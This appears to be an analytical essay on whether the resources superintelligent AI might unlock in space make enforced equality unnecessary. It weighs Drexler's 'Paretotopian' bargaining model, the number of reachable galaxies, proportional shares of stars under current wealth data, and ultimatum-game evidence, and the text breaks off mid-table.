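# Whether cosmic abundance makes enforced equality unnecessary: the case for honoring existing claims

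## The argument and its premises

Superintelligence means AI that outdoes people at every kind of mental work. *AI 2040* (2026), a policy scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the phrase "smarter than humans in every way". Many people who take the prospect seriously expect such AI to make the matter and energy of space usable, first in the solar system and later in other galaxies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include allocating these resources among the challenges that new norms, laws and institutions would have to meet.

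Suppose superintelligent AI works as its makers hoped and acts in people's interests. It could divide the resources of space equally among everyone, or it could leave present ownership in place, unequal as it is, and let everyone grow rich. In the second case, a family with a billionth of the world's wealth would own a billionth of something vastly larger. Some writers think this would be good enough, so nobody would need to enforce equality. Enforced equality means a rule, upheld by a government or an AI, that keeps everyone's resources equal. Existing claims are the property and other entitlements that people or institutions hold before superintelligent AI arrives, such as a house, company stock or a pension.

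People may never deliberately choose between enforcing equality and honoring existing claims. A commenter on Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), apparently the blogger Scott Alexander, distinguishes two ways an AI might be "aligned", meaning that it does what its makers intended. An AI aligned to moral goodness itself might redistribute all wealth, but the commenter considers this kind very hard to build and says mainstream research isn't aiming at it. Developers are more likely to produce an AI that follows their written rules, as a good remote employee would. In that case, the new economy would grow out of the old one and money might keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody has time to change the system. Existing claims would then survive by default, and the question would be whether anyone should override them.

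### The terms, in one small town

A hypothetical town has 100 residents who own $6 million in total. Ten have $510,000 each and the other ninety have $10,000 each. A resident's holding is the absolute amount they own, and their share is that amount as a fraction of the town's total. A poorer resident has a holding of $10,000 and a share of one six-hundredth. If the town's wealth grows a thousandfold, to $6 billion, and every claim is honored in proportion, the poorer residents will have $10 million each and the richer ones $510 million each. This growth multiplies every holding by a thousand without changing anyone's share.

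Economists measure how unequal a distribution is with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). This town's coefficient is 0.75. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the same figure for wealth in the United States, and 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest national income coefficient on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. The town's coefficient is the same before and after the growth because the measure depends only on shares. Two places with the same shares have the same coefficient, even if the poor have $10,000 in one and $10 million in the other.

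A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The town's growth qualifies, and so does the same growth followed by an equal division, which would give every resident $60 million. The ten richest would each have much less than $510 million, but still about 118 times what they started with.

Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on the baseline, the situation used to judge who is better or worse off. If the baseline is the town before it grew, both futures pass. If the baseline is either future, the other fails, because moving from honored claims to equal parts takes $450 million from each of ten people and gives $50 million to each of ninety, and the opposite move reverses those transfers. So the Pareto test gives no reason to prefer one way of dividing the $6 billion over the other.

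### The argument in five steps

No single author sets out the whole argument. Assembled from several, it runs like this:

1. Superintelligent AI will multiply the resources available to people enormously.
2. Gains in a person's well-being depend mainly on that person's absolute holding, and much less on their share.
3. Governments or AIs can honor existing claims while everyone's holding grows.
4. An expansion of this kind is therefore a Pareto improvement on the present.
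5. So enforcing equality is unnecessary.

The usual illustration of the expansion's size is a factor of a thousand, from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes more loosely of a "massive surplus that can satisfy everyone".

The claim about well-being rests on diminishing returns. Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of well-being. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If existing claims are honored, growth takes a poorer resident of the town from $10,000 to $10 million, which is about ten doublings. An equal division would add roughly two and a half more. On this assumption, the resident gets about four-fifths of the possible gain in well-being without any redistribution.

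Honoring existing claims benefits everyone only if the claims survive the arrival of superintelligence and everyone holds one worth something. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so growth in the value of existing wealth would not by itself help them. Many of these people live on wages, which full automation (machines able to replace human labor in producing everything people value) would take away. A defender of the argument therefore has to count some entitlement besides property, or add a new one. *AI 2040* adds some. By Alexander's account, its governments pay every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. The scenario's epilogue also distributes claims to galaxies broadly and then lets people trade them for assets on Earth, according to a critical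 essay, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026). People with wealth from before superintelligence could then buy up much of space, even though everyone began with a piece of it.

The fourth step follows from the first three if the baseline is the present. Drexler calls a future "Paretotopian" if it is reachable and a wide range of people today would strongly prefer it, with almost everyone better off and almost no one worse off than now. Unlike a strict Pareto improvement, this allows a few people to end up worse off. But it also requires a strong preference, so a gain of one dollar each would be a Pareto improvement without counting as Paretotopia.

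The last step goes from the claim that everyone does better than today to the conclusion that nobody need enforce equality. This requires the moral assumption that people who have gained that much have no remaining complaint serious enough to justify compulsion. The first four steps do not supply that assumption.

### Three conclusions that writers run together

The same facts about abundance turn up in support of three claims that need separate support.

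One claim is a prediction that people will have less reason to fight over shares, and it is the one Drexler argues for. If a reasonable portion of the gains already makes someone vastly richer, risking a war to get nearly everything is a bad bet. Because the prediction is about incentives, it could be true even if everyone thought the division unjust. A resident with $10 million might refuse to gamble it on a fight for $60 million and still believe that the town had cheated them.

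Another is the moral judgment that an unequal division would be acceptable. Step 5 of the argument belongs here, because "unnecessary" means only that equality is not required. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an overview of hopeful futures on the EA Forum, separates this judgment from the prediction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) It treats the effect of abundance on incentives as a description of why cooperation might emerge, separately from the question of what norms should govern people who live side by side. It also observes that free bargaining leads to efficient outcomes "but says nothing about fair ones". Within the moral judgment, the critic of *AI 2040* distinguishes preferring a future from finding it acceptable. The critic would take that scenario over most futures, and would count humanity lucky to get it,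 but refuses to call its permanent inequality acceptable.

The claim that an equal division would be wrong is much stronger, and abundance alone does not support it. If the town's residents voted to split the $6 billion equally, the ten richest would each still be more than a hundred times richer than before, so the objection would have to be that the extra $450 million was already theirs by right. That requires a theory of property that explains why owning a house or a block of stock in 2026 should entitle someone to a proportionate piece of space that nobody had yet reached.

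Drexler wants "some reasonable division of gains" and advises each party to aim for an outcome that looks at least reasonably fair to the others. Preserving existing proportions might meet that description, but so might many other divisions.

### Who has argued what

The idea that plenty could make property rules pointless is much older than AI, and David Hume and Karl Marx both had versions of it. Its current form goes back to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in which Drexler (2018) told a conference of effective altruists in London that advanced AI could end poverty "while preserving relative wealth". In his example, which he said was serious, the billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the global poor would stay at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft.

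The question came up again in the debate over what happens to wealth once machines do all the work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, warned that AI would entrench existing powers and weaken society's incentive to care about people. Alexander's response, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), restates the economic point that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice and so earns the same return, the economy may grow spectacularly, as the town did on a smaller scale, while the distribution of wealth stays the same.

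In December 2025, Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, argued that the distribution would grow ever more unequal unless governments taxed capital heavily and worldwide. In the note introducing their essay, Patel imagines the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Alexander replied within weeks in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), telling anxious professionals in Silicon Valley that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, "you'll be fine". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander's worst case is a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. His tone is joking, but he clearly expresses the view that small shares are nothing to fear. The AI Futures Project published its scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast,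 and the critique of its epilogue followed the same month.

A separate supporting argument is about whether property would last. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes letting AIs own property. He argues that they would come to depend on the property system and so would have a reason not to rob or kill the humans who also rely on it.

The main objections are these:

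- Human property rights may simply not survive superintelligence, as Lermen argues and as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also suspects in *Dos Capital*, where he lists respect for private claims "at unlimited scale" among the unstated assumptions of Trammell and Patel.
- Even a friendly legal order would struggle to protect claims scattered across space, since, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) notes, news of a galaxy's conquest might take millions of years to reach its neighbors.
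- Shares will drift apart under full automation, because some owners save more and earn higher returns than others and nothing pulls them back.
- A larger share may buy something more important than luxury, namely time: the critic of *AI 2040* reckons that the owner of one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand.
- Some people may have linear values, goals for which twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and for them diminishing returns never set in.
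- Positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on how much others have, stay scarce however rich everyone becomes.
- Wealth is also power, and those who hold most of it could use it to change the laws or simply to take what the rest have, a danger that Drexler himself leaves partly open when he calls the desire for power over others "problematic".
- If people expect to keep whatever they hold on the day superintelligence arrives, they have every reason to grab as much as they can beforehand, and to fight safety measures that might delay the payoff.
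- The division would make permanent an accident of timing, namely who happened to be rich in the decade when the technology appeared.

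## How much there is to divide

Energy is a convenient measure of abundance because almost everything people make or do requires some. In 2025 the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That averages 19 trillion watts, or about 2,300 watts for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times as much as the world's supply. If machines in orbit captured all of it and everyone got an equal share, each person would have more than 2,500 times the energy that all of humanity uses now.

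Drexler's thousandfold expansion looks cautious by comparison. A thousand times today's energy supply is only about a tenth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Energy is not the same as wealth, and more of it won't create more beachfront in Malibu, but the solar system has enough energy for an expansion of this size.

There is far more to divide beyond the solar system. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and is about 100 billion times as luminous as the Sun. An equal division would give each person about twelve stars, setting aside whether anyone may lawfully own one.

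### Why most galaxies are out of reach

The observable universe holds about 400 billion galaxies. Ord calculates that spacecraft leaving now could reach at most 17.5 billion of them, a figure he rounds to 20 billion because the density of galaxies is uncertain. The rest are too far away to reach even at the speed of light.

The reason is that the space between groups of galaxies is stretching, and on the standard model of cosmology the stretching will keep speeding up until distances double every 12 billion years. Imagine a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. Light always covers one light-year per year, but once distances have doubled, a year's travel takes it only half a light-year across the map, and after the next doubling only a quarter. The total distance that light leaving now can ever cover on the map is

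r = c ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the factor by which distances have grown since today. If distances doubled exactly every 12 billion years from now on, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of the map in the first doubling period, 4.3 billion in the second, 2.2 billion in the third, and so on. The sum never exceeds 17.3 billion. Ord's fuller calculation, which includes the effect of matter on the present expansion, gives 16.5 billion light-years.

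A year's travel takes a ship further across the map the earlier it happens, so a ship that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. The reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, or around one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would put 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable. A century of negotiations over who gets what would lose about 300 galaxies out of 20 billion, so there is no physical reason to rush the division.

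A ship's speed matters much more than how promptly it leaves. The distance it can reach is proportional to its speed, so the volume of space within reach is proportional to the cube of its speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, people could reach a thousandth as many galaxies as at light speed, or 20 million, and about 400 people would have to share each one.

These figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, never weakens. Measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, suggest that it may already be weakening. According to *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025), the DESI team found a preference for changing dark energy of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other data it added, which is below the 5 sigma physicists usually want before they announce a discovery.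 *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a model in which dark energy can turn negative, and finds a 93.8 percent probability that the expansion eventually stops and the universe collapses. That probability depends heavily on the model and its starting assumptions, and in the best-fitting version the universe does not collapse. The model gives no date for the reversal. Slower expansion could put more galaxies within reach, while a collapse could leave too little time to use them, so the estimate of 20 billion applies only to the standard model.

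### Equal parts

Dividing 20 billion galaxies among 8 billion people gives each person 2.5, or 2.2 with Ord's unrounded figure. Ord estimates that the region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives a separate estimate of 2 × 10²¹, near the bottom of that range, which would be 250 billion stars per person.

But most of these galaxies are smaller and dimmer than ours. By Ord's figures, the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies but gives off only about a billion times as much power as the Milky Way. An equal share of that starlight is about an eighth of the Milky Way's output, which is still as much as 12 billion Suns produce.

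Starlight may be the wrong thing to count. Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy, so a civilization that learned to exploit black holes could get far more energy from the same galaxy. But about 98 percent of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. Alien civilizations might also have claimed some of the region first. Even if the estimate of an equal share were a hundred times too high, the share would not be small by present standards.

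### Parts in proportion to present wealth

The blog post *If the stars were given out today* calculates how many stars each person would get if they were divided in proportion to current wealth. It starts from about $450 trillion of personal wealth worldwide in 2022, and assumes 100 billion stars in the Milky Way and 2 × 10²¹ in the reachable universe. Dividing only the Milky Way would give a person one star for about every $4,500 of wealth, while dividing the whole reachable universe would give 4.4 million stars for every dollar.

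The post takes its wealth distribution from the 2024 edition of an annual survey by the Swiss bank UBS. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) has newer data, for the end of 2025, when total wealth in the 56 markets it covers was about $518 trillion. Redoing the calculation with these data, and counting adults only, gives the following averages:

| Net worth | Stars each, Milky Way only (post) | Same, 2025 data | Milky Ways each, whole reachable universe (post) | Same, 2025 data |
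|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 30 | 66 | 6 | 13 |
| Over $1 million | 400 | 830 | 79 | 170 |

(A "Milky Way" here means 100 billion stars, whatever galaxies they happen to be in.)

The newer figures are about twice as high, but hardly any of the increase comes from economic growth. UBS reports each group as a percentage of adults, while the post applies those percentages to all 8 billion people. Applying the 2025 percentages to all 8 billion people gives the lowest group 0.18 of a star, or 3.6 percent of a Milky Way, close to the original result.

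Counting only the adults in the sample errs in the opposite direction, because it leaves out some 1.7 billion adults in countries that together own less than 8 percent of the world's wealth. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* covers all 5.6 billion adults and finds that the poorer half own 2 percent of the wealth. They would average 0.7 stars each from the Milky Way, or the equivalent of about 14 percent of the Milky Way each from the whole reachable universe. The richest 1 percent own 37 percent of the wealth and would average 660 stars each from the Milky Way alone. These groups don't exactly match the post's, but its orders of magnitude are still right.

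Elon Musk's $432 billion at the end of 2024 would have bought him about 100 million stars in the Milky Way. If the division covered everything within reach, each of the 26 people worth more than $50 billion would get the equivalent of around 5 million Milky Ways.

The post's author finds it hard to imagine anyone being left unsatisfied if people divide the whole reachable universe. Under the smaller division, each person would get 0.16 of a star, which means sharing one with about five other people. That share would still provide about three trillion times as much energy as humanity uses today.

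### Which scale, and how soon

How much the poor lose from an unequal division depends on how far the expansion goes. In the hypothetical town, thousandfold growth without equal division gave the poorer residents about four-fifths of the gain in well-being they could have had from both. The real world is more unequal. In the UBS data, the average adult owns about $135,000, while the average adult in the lowest group owns about $2,000. Equal division would multiply the lowest group's average by 68, or about six doublings.

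If utility is logarithmic, we can calculate how much of the total gain this person would get from growth alone. The table is based on the crude assumption that wealth grows in proportion to energy use.

| Energy in use | Multiple of today's | Doublings from growth | Part of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's supply | 10 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Drexler's example | 1,000 | 10 | 62% |
| The Sun | 2 × 10¹³ | 44 | 88% |
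| The Milky Way | 2 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 93% |
| The reachable universe | 2 × 10³³ | 111 | 95% |

The case for leaving shares alone is quite strong if people use the whole output of the Sun, and expanding to other galaxies makes it little stronger. With only tenfold growth, most of the possible gain would come from redistribution.

But the resources in this table would become available in order, with enormous gaps between them. Sunlight takes eight minutes to reach the Earth, so collecting more of it mainly requires building the machines. Reaching the far side of the Milky Way would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light. Ord estimates that travelers at that speed would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies, more than twice the present age of the universe. Full automation could end most wages long before a ship reached even the nearest star.

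The first row or two of the table therefore apply to someone who has just lost their job. After tenfold growth, the average adult in the lowest group would own about $20,000. At a 5 percent return, that pays $1,000 a year, which is not much to live on without wages unless prices have collapsed.

This person might also own a claim to a fraction of a distant star and could try to sell it, but the price would depend on how patient the buyers were. If buyers discounted the future by just 1 percent a year, they would pay about a 20,000th as much for a star due in 1,000 years as for the same star now. They would pay effectively nothing for a galaxy due in a billion years. Only buyers who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present would pay more, and the seller might not find any.

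### Zero times a thousand

The averages also hide the people at the very bottom. Growth alone does less for people who start with less. On the same assumptions, an adult with $20 would get 44 percent of the possible gain from a thousandfold expansion, compared with 62 percent for one with $2,000. An adult with nothing would get none of it, however large the expansion. If the town had a 101st resident who owned nothing, that person would still own nothing when everyone else was a multimillionaire.

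Applied literally, the proportional rule would also multiply debts, turning a $10,000 debt into $10 million. A more sensible version would leave debts unchanged and multiply only what people own. But someone who owes more than they own could still end up with nothing, and after full automation they would have no wages to pay off the debt.

This situation is common. Besides the quarter of Americans whom Trammell and Patel mention, the poorer half of South Africans together owe more than they own, according to Peoples Dispatch's account of the *World Inequality Report 2026*. The insurer Allianz found that the poorest tenth of people in the countries it covers have, in total, more debt than financial assets. Allianz's *Distribution* cautions that this tenth includes many indebted people in rich countries. Some of them may not be poor, because the measure counts mortgages but leaves out houses.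 Most children also own next to nothing and would depend on what their parents received. The World Inequality Lab's population figures imply that there are about 2.6 billion children.

Net worth also leaves out earning power. A newly qualified doctor with large student loans may have a lower net worth than a subsistence farmer, but today that hardly matters, because the doctor can expect decades of high pay. Full automation would eliminate the future salary and leave the loans. Even if people divided only the Milky Way, the farmer would get about one star for every $5,000 the farm was worth. The doctor would get none unless the division came with transfers to people who had nothing.

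## How a thousandfold expansion changes incentives

Drexler predicts that abundance will give people less reason to fight over shares. He bases this on a very simple model in which two parties divide a single quantity of resources. He presented the model in his 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and refined it in a 2024 essay of the same name.

### Two parties, three totals

Each party starts with half a unit. If the total can't grow, whatever one party gains the other loses. Under logarithmic utility, a holding of Q has a value of log Q, so in base 10 every tenfold increase adds 1 and every doubling adds about 0.30. A party that takes 90 percent of a fixed total gains 0.26 in value while the other loses 0.70, so taking more benefits that party even though it lowers the combined value.

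If the total grows by 50 percent, an equal split gives each party 0.75 units. If one party takes 90 percent, it gets 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what that party had before the growth. After a thousandfold expansion, taking 90 percent leaves the other party with 100 units, 200 times its original holding. The table shows each party's change in utility from its starting level.

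| Total | Holdings after an equal split | Holdings after a 90% grab | Each party's gain from an equal split | Grabber's gain | Other party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 each | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 each | 1.35 and 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 | 500 each | 900 and 100 | 3.00 | 3.26 | 2.30 |

A party that starts with half the total and ends with a tenth is better off only if the total has grown more than fivefold. A thousandfold expansion is so far past this point that one side can be extremely greedy and the other will still be much richer than before.

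Drexler's argument requires the whole thousandfold expansion to happen within the period that today's decision-makers are planning for. Nobody has had to plan for growth this fast. His essay puts the world economy's usual growth at about 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which it takes 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold.

### When a grab pays

A party that tries to take nearly everything will probably meet resistance, and it may fail. Suppose failure puts it back where it started, with half a unit and no part of the growth. If resources grow by a factor of G, a 90 percent grab is better than an equal split only if its chance of success is greater than

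log G / log(1.8 × G).

Ninety percent of the total is 1.8 times half of it, hence the factor of 1.8. At 50 percent growth, the threshold is 41 percent, so two evenly matched parties would both be tempted. At thousandfold growth, the threshold is 92 percent.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because rivals may hide their capabilities and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. This seems right for two powers of similar strength. But a government could overestimate its chances, and if one party had a 95 percent chance of winning, the grab would be the better choice under the model. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* therefore lists as one assumption of such arguments that no single actor is strong enough to impose an outcome.

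The threshold also depends on how much the grabber would lose by failing. If a failed grab left it with a tenth of its original holding, the threshold would rise to 94 percent. If failure could mean losing everything, a grab would never be worth it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This result is a quirk of the formula, but Drexler does have outcomes like global destruction in mind.

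The result changes much more if failure is milder. Suppose the grabber loses the fight but still gets a tenth of the expanded total. It then needs a 73 percent chance of success whether resources grow by half, a thousandfold or not at all, because going from 50 to 90 percent of the total adds 0.26 to its utility at every scale. Under logarithmic utility, growth deters a grab only if the grabber could lose the growth itself by fighting.

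A war between countries armed with superintelligent AI might well wipe out a country's gains from the expansion. A lawsuit or an election probably wouldn't, since the losing side usually keeps what it would have had anyway. If a poor majority tries to redistribute the gains by vote and fails, its members still get whatever growth their existing claims bring them. Abundance may therefore discourage wars over shares, but it gives a poor voter no selfish reason to leave existing proportions alone.

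### How fast the value of more falls off

Logarithmic utility is only one assumption about how people value resources. The next table repeats the original calculation, in which failure returns the grabber to the start, under two other assumptions.

| How a party values resources | Threshold at 50% growth | Threshold at a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much is always worth twice as much | 29% | 56% |
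| Every doubling adds the same | 41% | 92% |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the one before | 53% | 99.96% |

With linear values (the first row), the threshold stays at about 56 percent however large the expansion. The last row describes people whose desires can be fully satisfied. Drexler's essay mentions such desires as a further reason for peace, along with goods like information that any number of people can use at once. If both parties can have the same cure for a disease, neither gains by taking it from the other.

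Parties with linear values may still prefer a deal to a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that rivals with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one side takes everything. Suppose two equally strong parties fight over 1,000 units and the fighting destroys a tenth of them. Each can expect 450 on average, less than the 500 it would get from an equal split. But if one has an 80 percent chance of winning, it can expect 720 and has no reason to accept 500. The two might still make a deal, but its terms would reflect their relative strength.

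### Billionaires with starships

Drexler's two parties start out equal, unlike people today. But in his talk he extends the same reasoning to existing inequality, using the example of billionaires who get starships and poor people who get orbital spacecraft. The poor would have so much to lose that fighting over who ranks higher would make little sense.

Suppose one party in the model starts with 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and growth preserves these proportions. After a thousandfold expansion, the poorer party has 100, a gain of 3.00. If it fought for an equal split and won, it would have 500, a gain of 3.70. Assuming again that failure would return it to its starting point, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 81 percent. With 50 percent growth, a 20 percent chance would be enough. The expansion therefore makes rebellion much less worthwhile, even for a party that starts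 with a ninth of what its rival has.

The effect is weaker for people who are further behind. In the UBS data, the average adult with less than $10,000 owns about 1/68 of the average for all adults. For that person, fighting for equal division is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 62 percent after a thousandfold expansion, or above 9 percent after 50 percent growth. Someone who owns nothing gets nothing from proportional growth and so has nothing to lose by fighting. Abundance therefore does least to pacify the people with the most reason to complain about existing proportions, unless somebody gives them a claim of their own.

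The model also leaves out what the rich party might do with its advantage. In the talk, Drexler says people object to others' wealth and security because the wealthy tend to use both at everyone else's expense, and he treats preventing this as a harder problem than ending poverty. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* concedes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", and relies on defensive technology for security.

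### One large decision, seen from today

Drexler knows that a plain logarithm doesn't fully support his conclusion. He claims that the difference between getting 50 and 90 percent becomes relatively small after a thousandfold expansion, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale the difference is 0.26 both before and after. In a footnote, he explains what he means with the example of someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. He thinks most such people would care far more about doubling that income than about getting $200 million a year instead of $100 million, because they would judge both doublings from the perspective of their current income.

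This is psychologically plausible and makes the case for peace stronger than the 92 percent figure suggests, but it also makes that case depend on timing. Someone who has lived on $100 million a year for a decade may think of it as normal and want a second $100 million as much as they once wanted a second $100,000. The settlement would then have to hold among people who no longer thought it generous. Drexler's argument addresses the decision before the expansion much more than whether the parties would remain content afterward.

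He also assumes that the parties face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion, but the same growth could arrive in steps. Seventeen successive increases of 50 percent, for example, would multiply resources by 985. If the parties bargained again at each step from equal holdings, and a failed grab lost them only that step's growth, the threshold would be 41 percent every time, and they would be as tempted to fight as in an ordinary economy.

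Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how fast the expansion comes and how far ahead people look. In *AI 2040*, the citizens' dividend grows 64-fold in two years, fast enough for governments to treat it as one change. The resources of space as a whole are harder to treat this way, because machines could capture much of the Sun's output long before anyone reached another galaxy. A party that had agreed to share sunlight might reopen the agreement when the first interstellar ships were ready.

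The parties must also believe that the expansion is coming. If a government gives it a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expects resources to grow by half, its threshold for a grab rises only from the ordinary 41 percent to 64 percent. Drexler saw this problem in 2018, when he said that serious policy discussion left no room for realistic forecasts of advanced technology. He hoped that unofficial diplomacy could prepare draft agreements in advance. He thought that once leaders understood what was coming, a fight over the resources of the South China Sea would look absurd.

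Leaders might instead fight over shares just before the expansion if they expect an early division to last. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this the danger of a "last scramble" and finds that accounts of abundance-driven cooperation don't explain how to prevent it. A country might also want a larger share for the power it brings. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever grabs the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority.

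Some conflicts aren't about resources. Drexler believes that competition for land shaped human warfare from the start, but he accepts that religion, ethnicity and old grievances now drive conflicts of their own, and that these would outlast the competition for land. If two groups claim the same holy site, a thousandfold expansion would still leave only one site. *Mapping Positive Visions* gives a lottery as the standard solution for goods that people can't divide, but notes that nobody has worked out how to set one up or enforce the result.

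### Offers that people refuse

The same incentives that discourage greed in the model also discourage resistance to it. Suppose one party has already claimed 900 of the 1,000 units and offers the second party the other 100. Accepting is worth 2.30 to the second party, and an equal split would be worth 3.00. If a failed fight would leave it with its original half unit, it should resist only if its chance of winning an equal split is above 77 percent. A cautious party would take the 100. But if the first party can count on that, claiming 900 isn't risky, and it loses its main reason to offer a fair division.

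People often turn down unfair offers even when refusing costs them money. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player receives a sum and proposes how to divide it with an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, they divide it that way, and if the partner refuses, neither gets anything. A partner who cared only about money would accept even the smallest possible amount. In the first such experiment, by Güth and colleagues in 1982, proposers offered substantial amounts and partners generally refused low offers, according to Karagözoğlu and Urhan's *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (2016).

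Refusing a low offer can be sensible as well as satisfying. Someone known to accept one dollar out of ten will keep getting offers of one dollar, while someone known to refuse may get four or five. The same goes for dividing space. Offering a country a hundredth of space might make it far richer than it is today, and so be a Pareto improvement on the present, but the country could still be right to refuse and hold out for more.

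This objection partly supports Drexler's argument. If people will refuse a lopsided offer even when refusing leaves them worse off, then greed is risky, and his advice to aim for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the others is good strategy. But people might not refuse when this much is at stake.

The best evidence suggests that many would not. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game with stakes that also varied by a factor of a thousand. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan's survey, 458 people in eight Indian villages played for sums from 20 rupees, about an hour and a half's pay, to 20,000 rupees, or 1,600 hours' pay. To get enough low offers, the researchers explained to proposers why such offers might make sense. In the group for which the survey gives figures, partners refused 46 percent of offers at 20 rupees, 36 percent at 200,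 20 percent at 2,000 and none at 20,000. Proposers also offered a smaller share as the sums grew.

The likely reason is that rejecting an unfair offer costs more when the stakes are higher. A fifth of 20 rupees is about 20 minutes' pay, while a fifth of 20,000 is eight weeks' pay. People who accept the larger sum may not have changed their minds about what is fair.

Other experiments give less clear results, and Karagözoğlu and Urhan find no consistent effect of stakes across the literature. When Slonim and Roth raised the sum in Slovakia from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' pay, refusals fell only from 17 to 9 percent. In a study by Straub and Murnighan, people asked about an imaginary million dollars wanted at least 10.5 percent on average. That implies they would have refused $100,000, though imaginary money is easier to refuse than real money.

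Real money didn't guarantee agreement either. Goldreich and Pomorski studied 1,246 online poker tournaments in which the last few players could agree to divide the prizes, which averaged about $80,000 per tournament. In about a third of the tournaments, somebody proposed a deal and the players failed to agree, and the size of the prize made little difference. But these players lost nothing by disagreeing, because they went on playing for the same money. Their situation resembles the version of Drexler's model in which a failed grab doesn't endanger the expansion, and in that version the size of the total doesn't matter.

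The Indian experiment is the closest to Drexler's case because its stakes were so large and refusal destroyed the whole sum. But its players were anonymous and played only once, so they couldn't gain a reputation for refusing bad offers. A country or political movement negotiating over space would have a reputation to protect, so it might be more stubborn. It would be rash to count on this, though. If very high stakes do make people accept almost anything, whoever makes the first offer can get away with offering very little.

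### How lopsided a settlement could be

After a thousandfold expansion, the model permits a very wide range of peaceful divisions. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of succeeding in a grab for 90 percent of the total, and failure again returns the grabber to its original half unit. With 50 percent growth, each would need at least 55 percent of the total to give up the attempt, so no division can satisfy both. With thousandfold growth, each would do better to accept any share above 2.1 percent than to attempt the grab. Any split from 50–50 to 97–3 would therefore keep the peace, whichever party got the smaller share.

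Nothing in the model favors one of these divisions over another. The result might depend on which party made the first offer or could wait longer, and present wealth would probably influence both. Preserving existing proportions is one possible settlement, and it has the practical advantage that everybody already knows roughly what they are. Drexler has shown why the parties might settle, but not that their settlement would be just, since even two countries that had contributed equally to the expansion might end up with a 97 to 3 split.

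## What counts as an existing claim

A rule that preserves existing proportions requires a list of what people already own, and that list would include almost nothing beyond the Earth. Satellites and probes have owners, but nobody owns the Sun or any other star. Honoring existing claims could therefore mean leaving people's houses, stock and pensions alone while dividing the rest of the universe by some other rule.

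Taken this literally, the principle allows almost any distribution. If the $5.994 billion that growth adds in the hypothetical town comes entirely from space and everyone keeps what they had before, the outcome depends on who gets the new wealth.

| Rule for the new wealth | Each of the 90 poorer residents | Each of the 10 richer residents | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing holdings | $10 million | $510 million | 0.75 |
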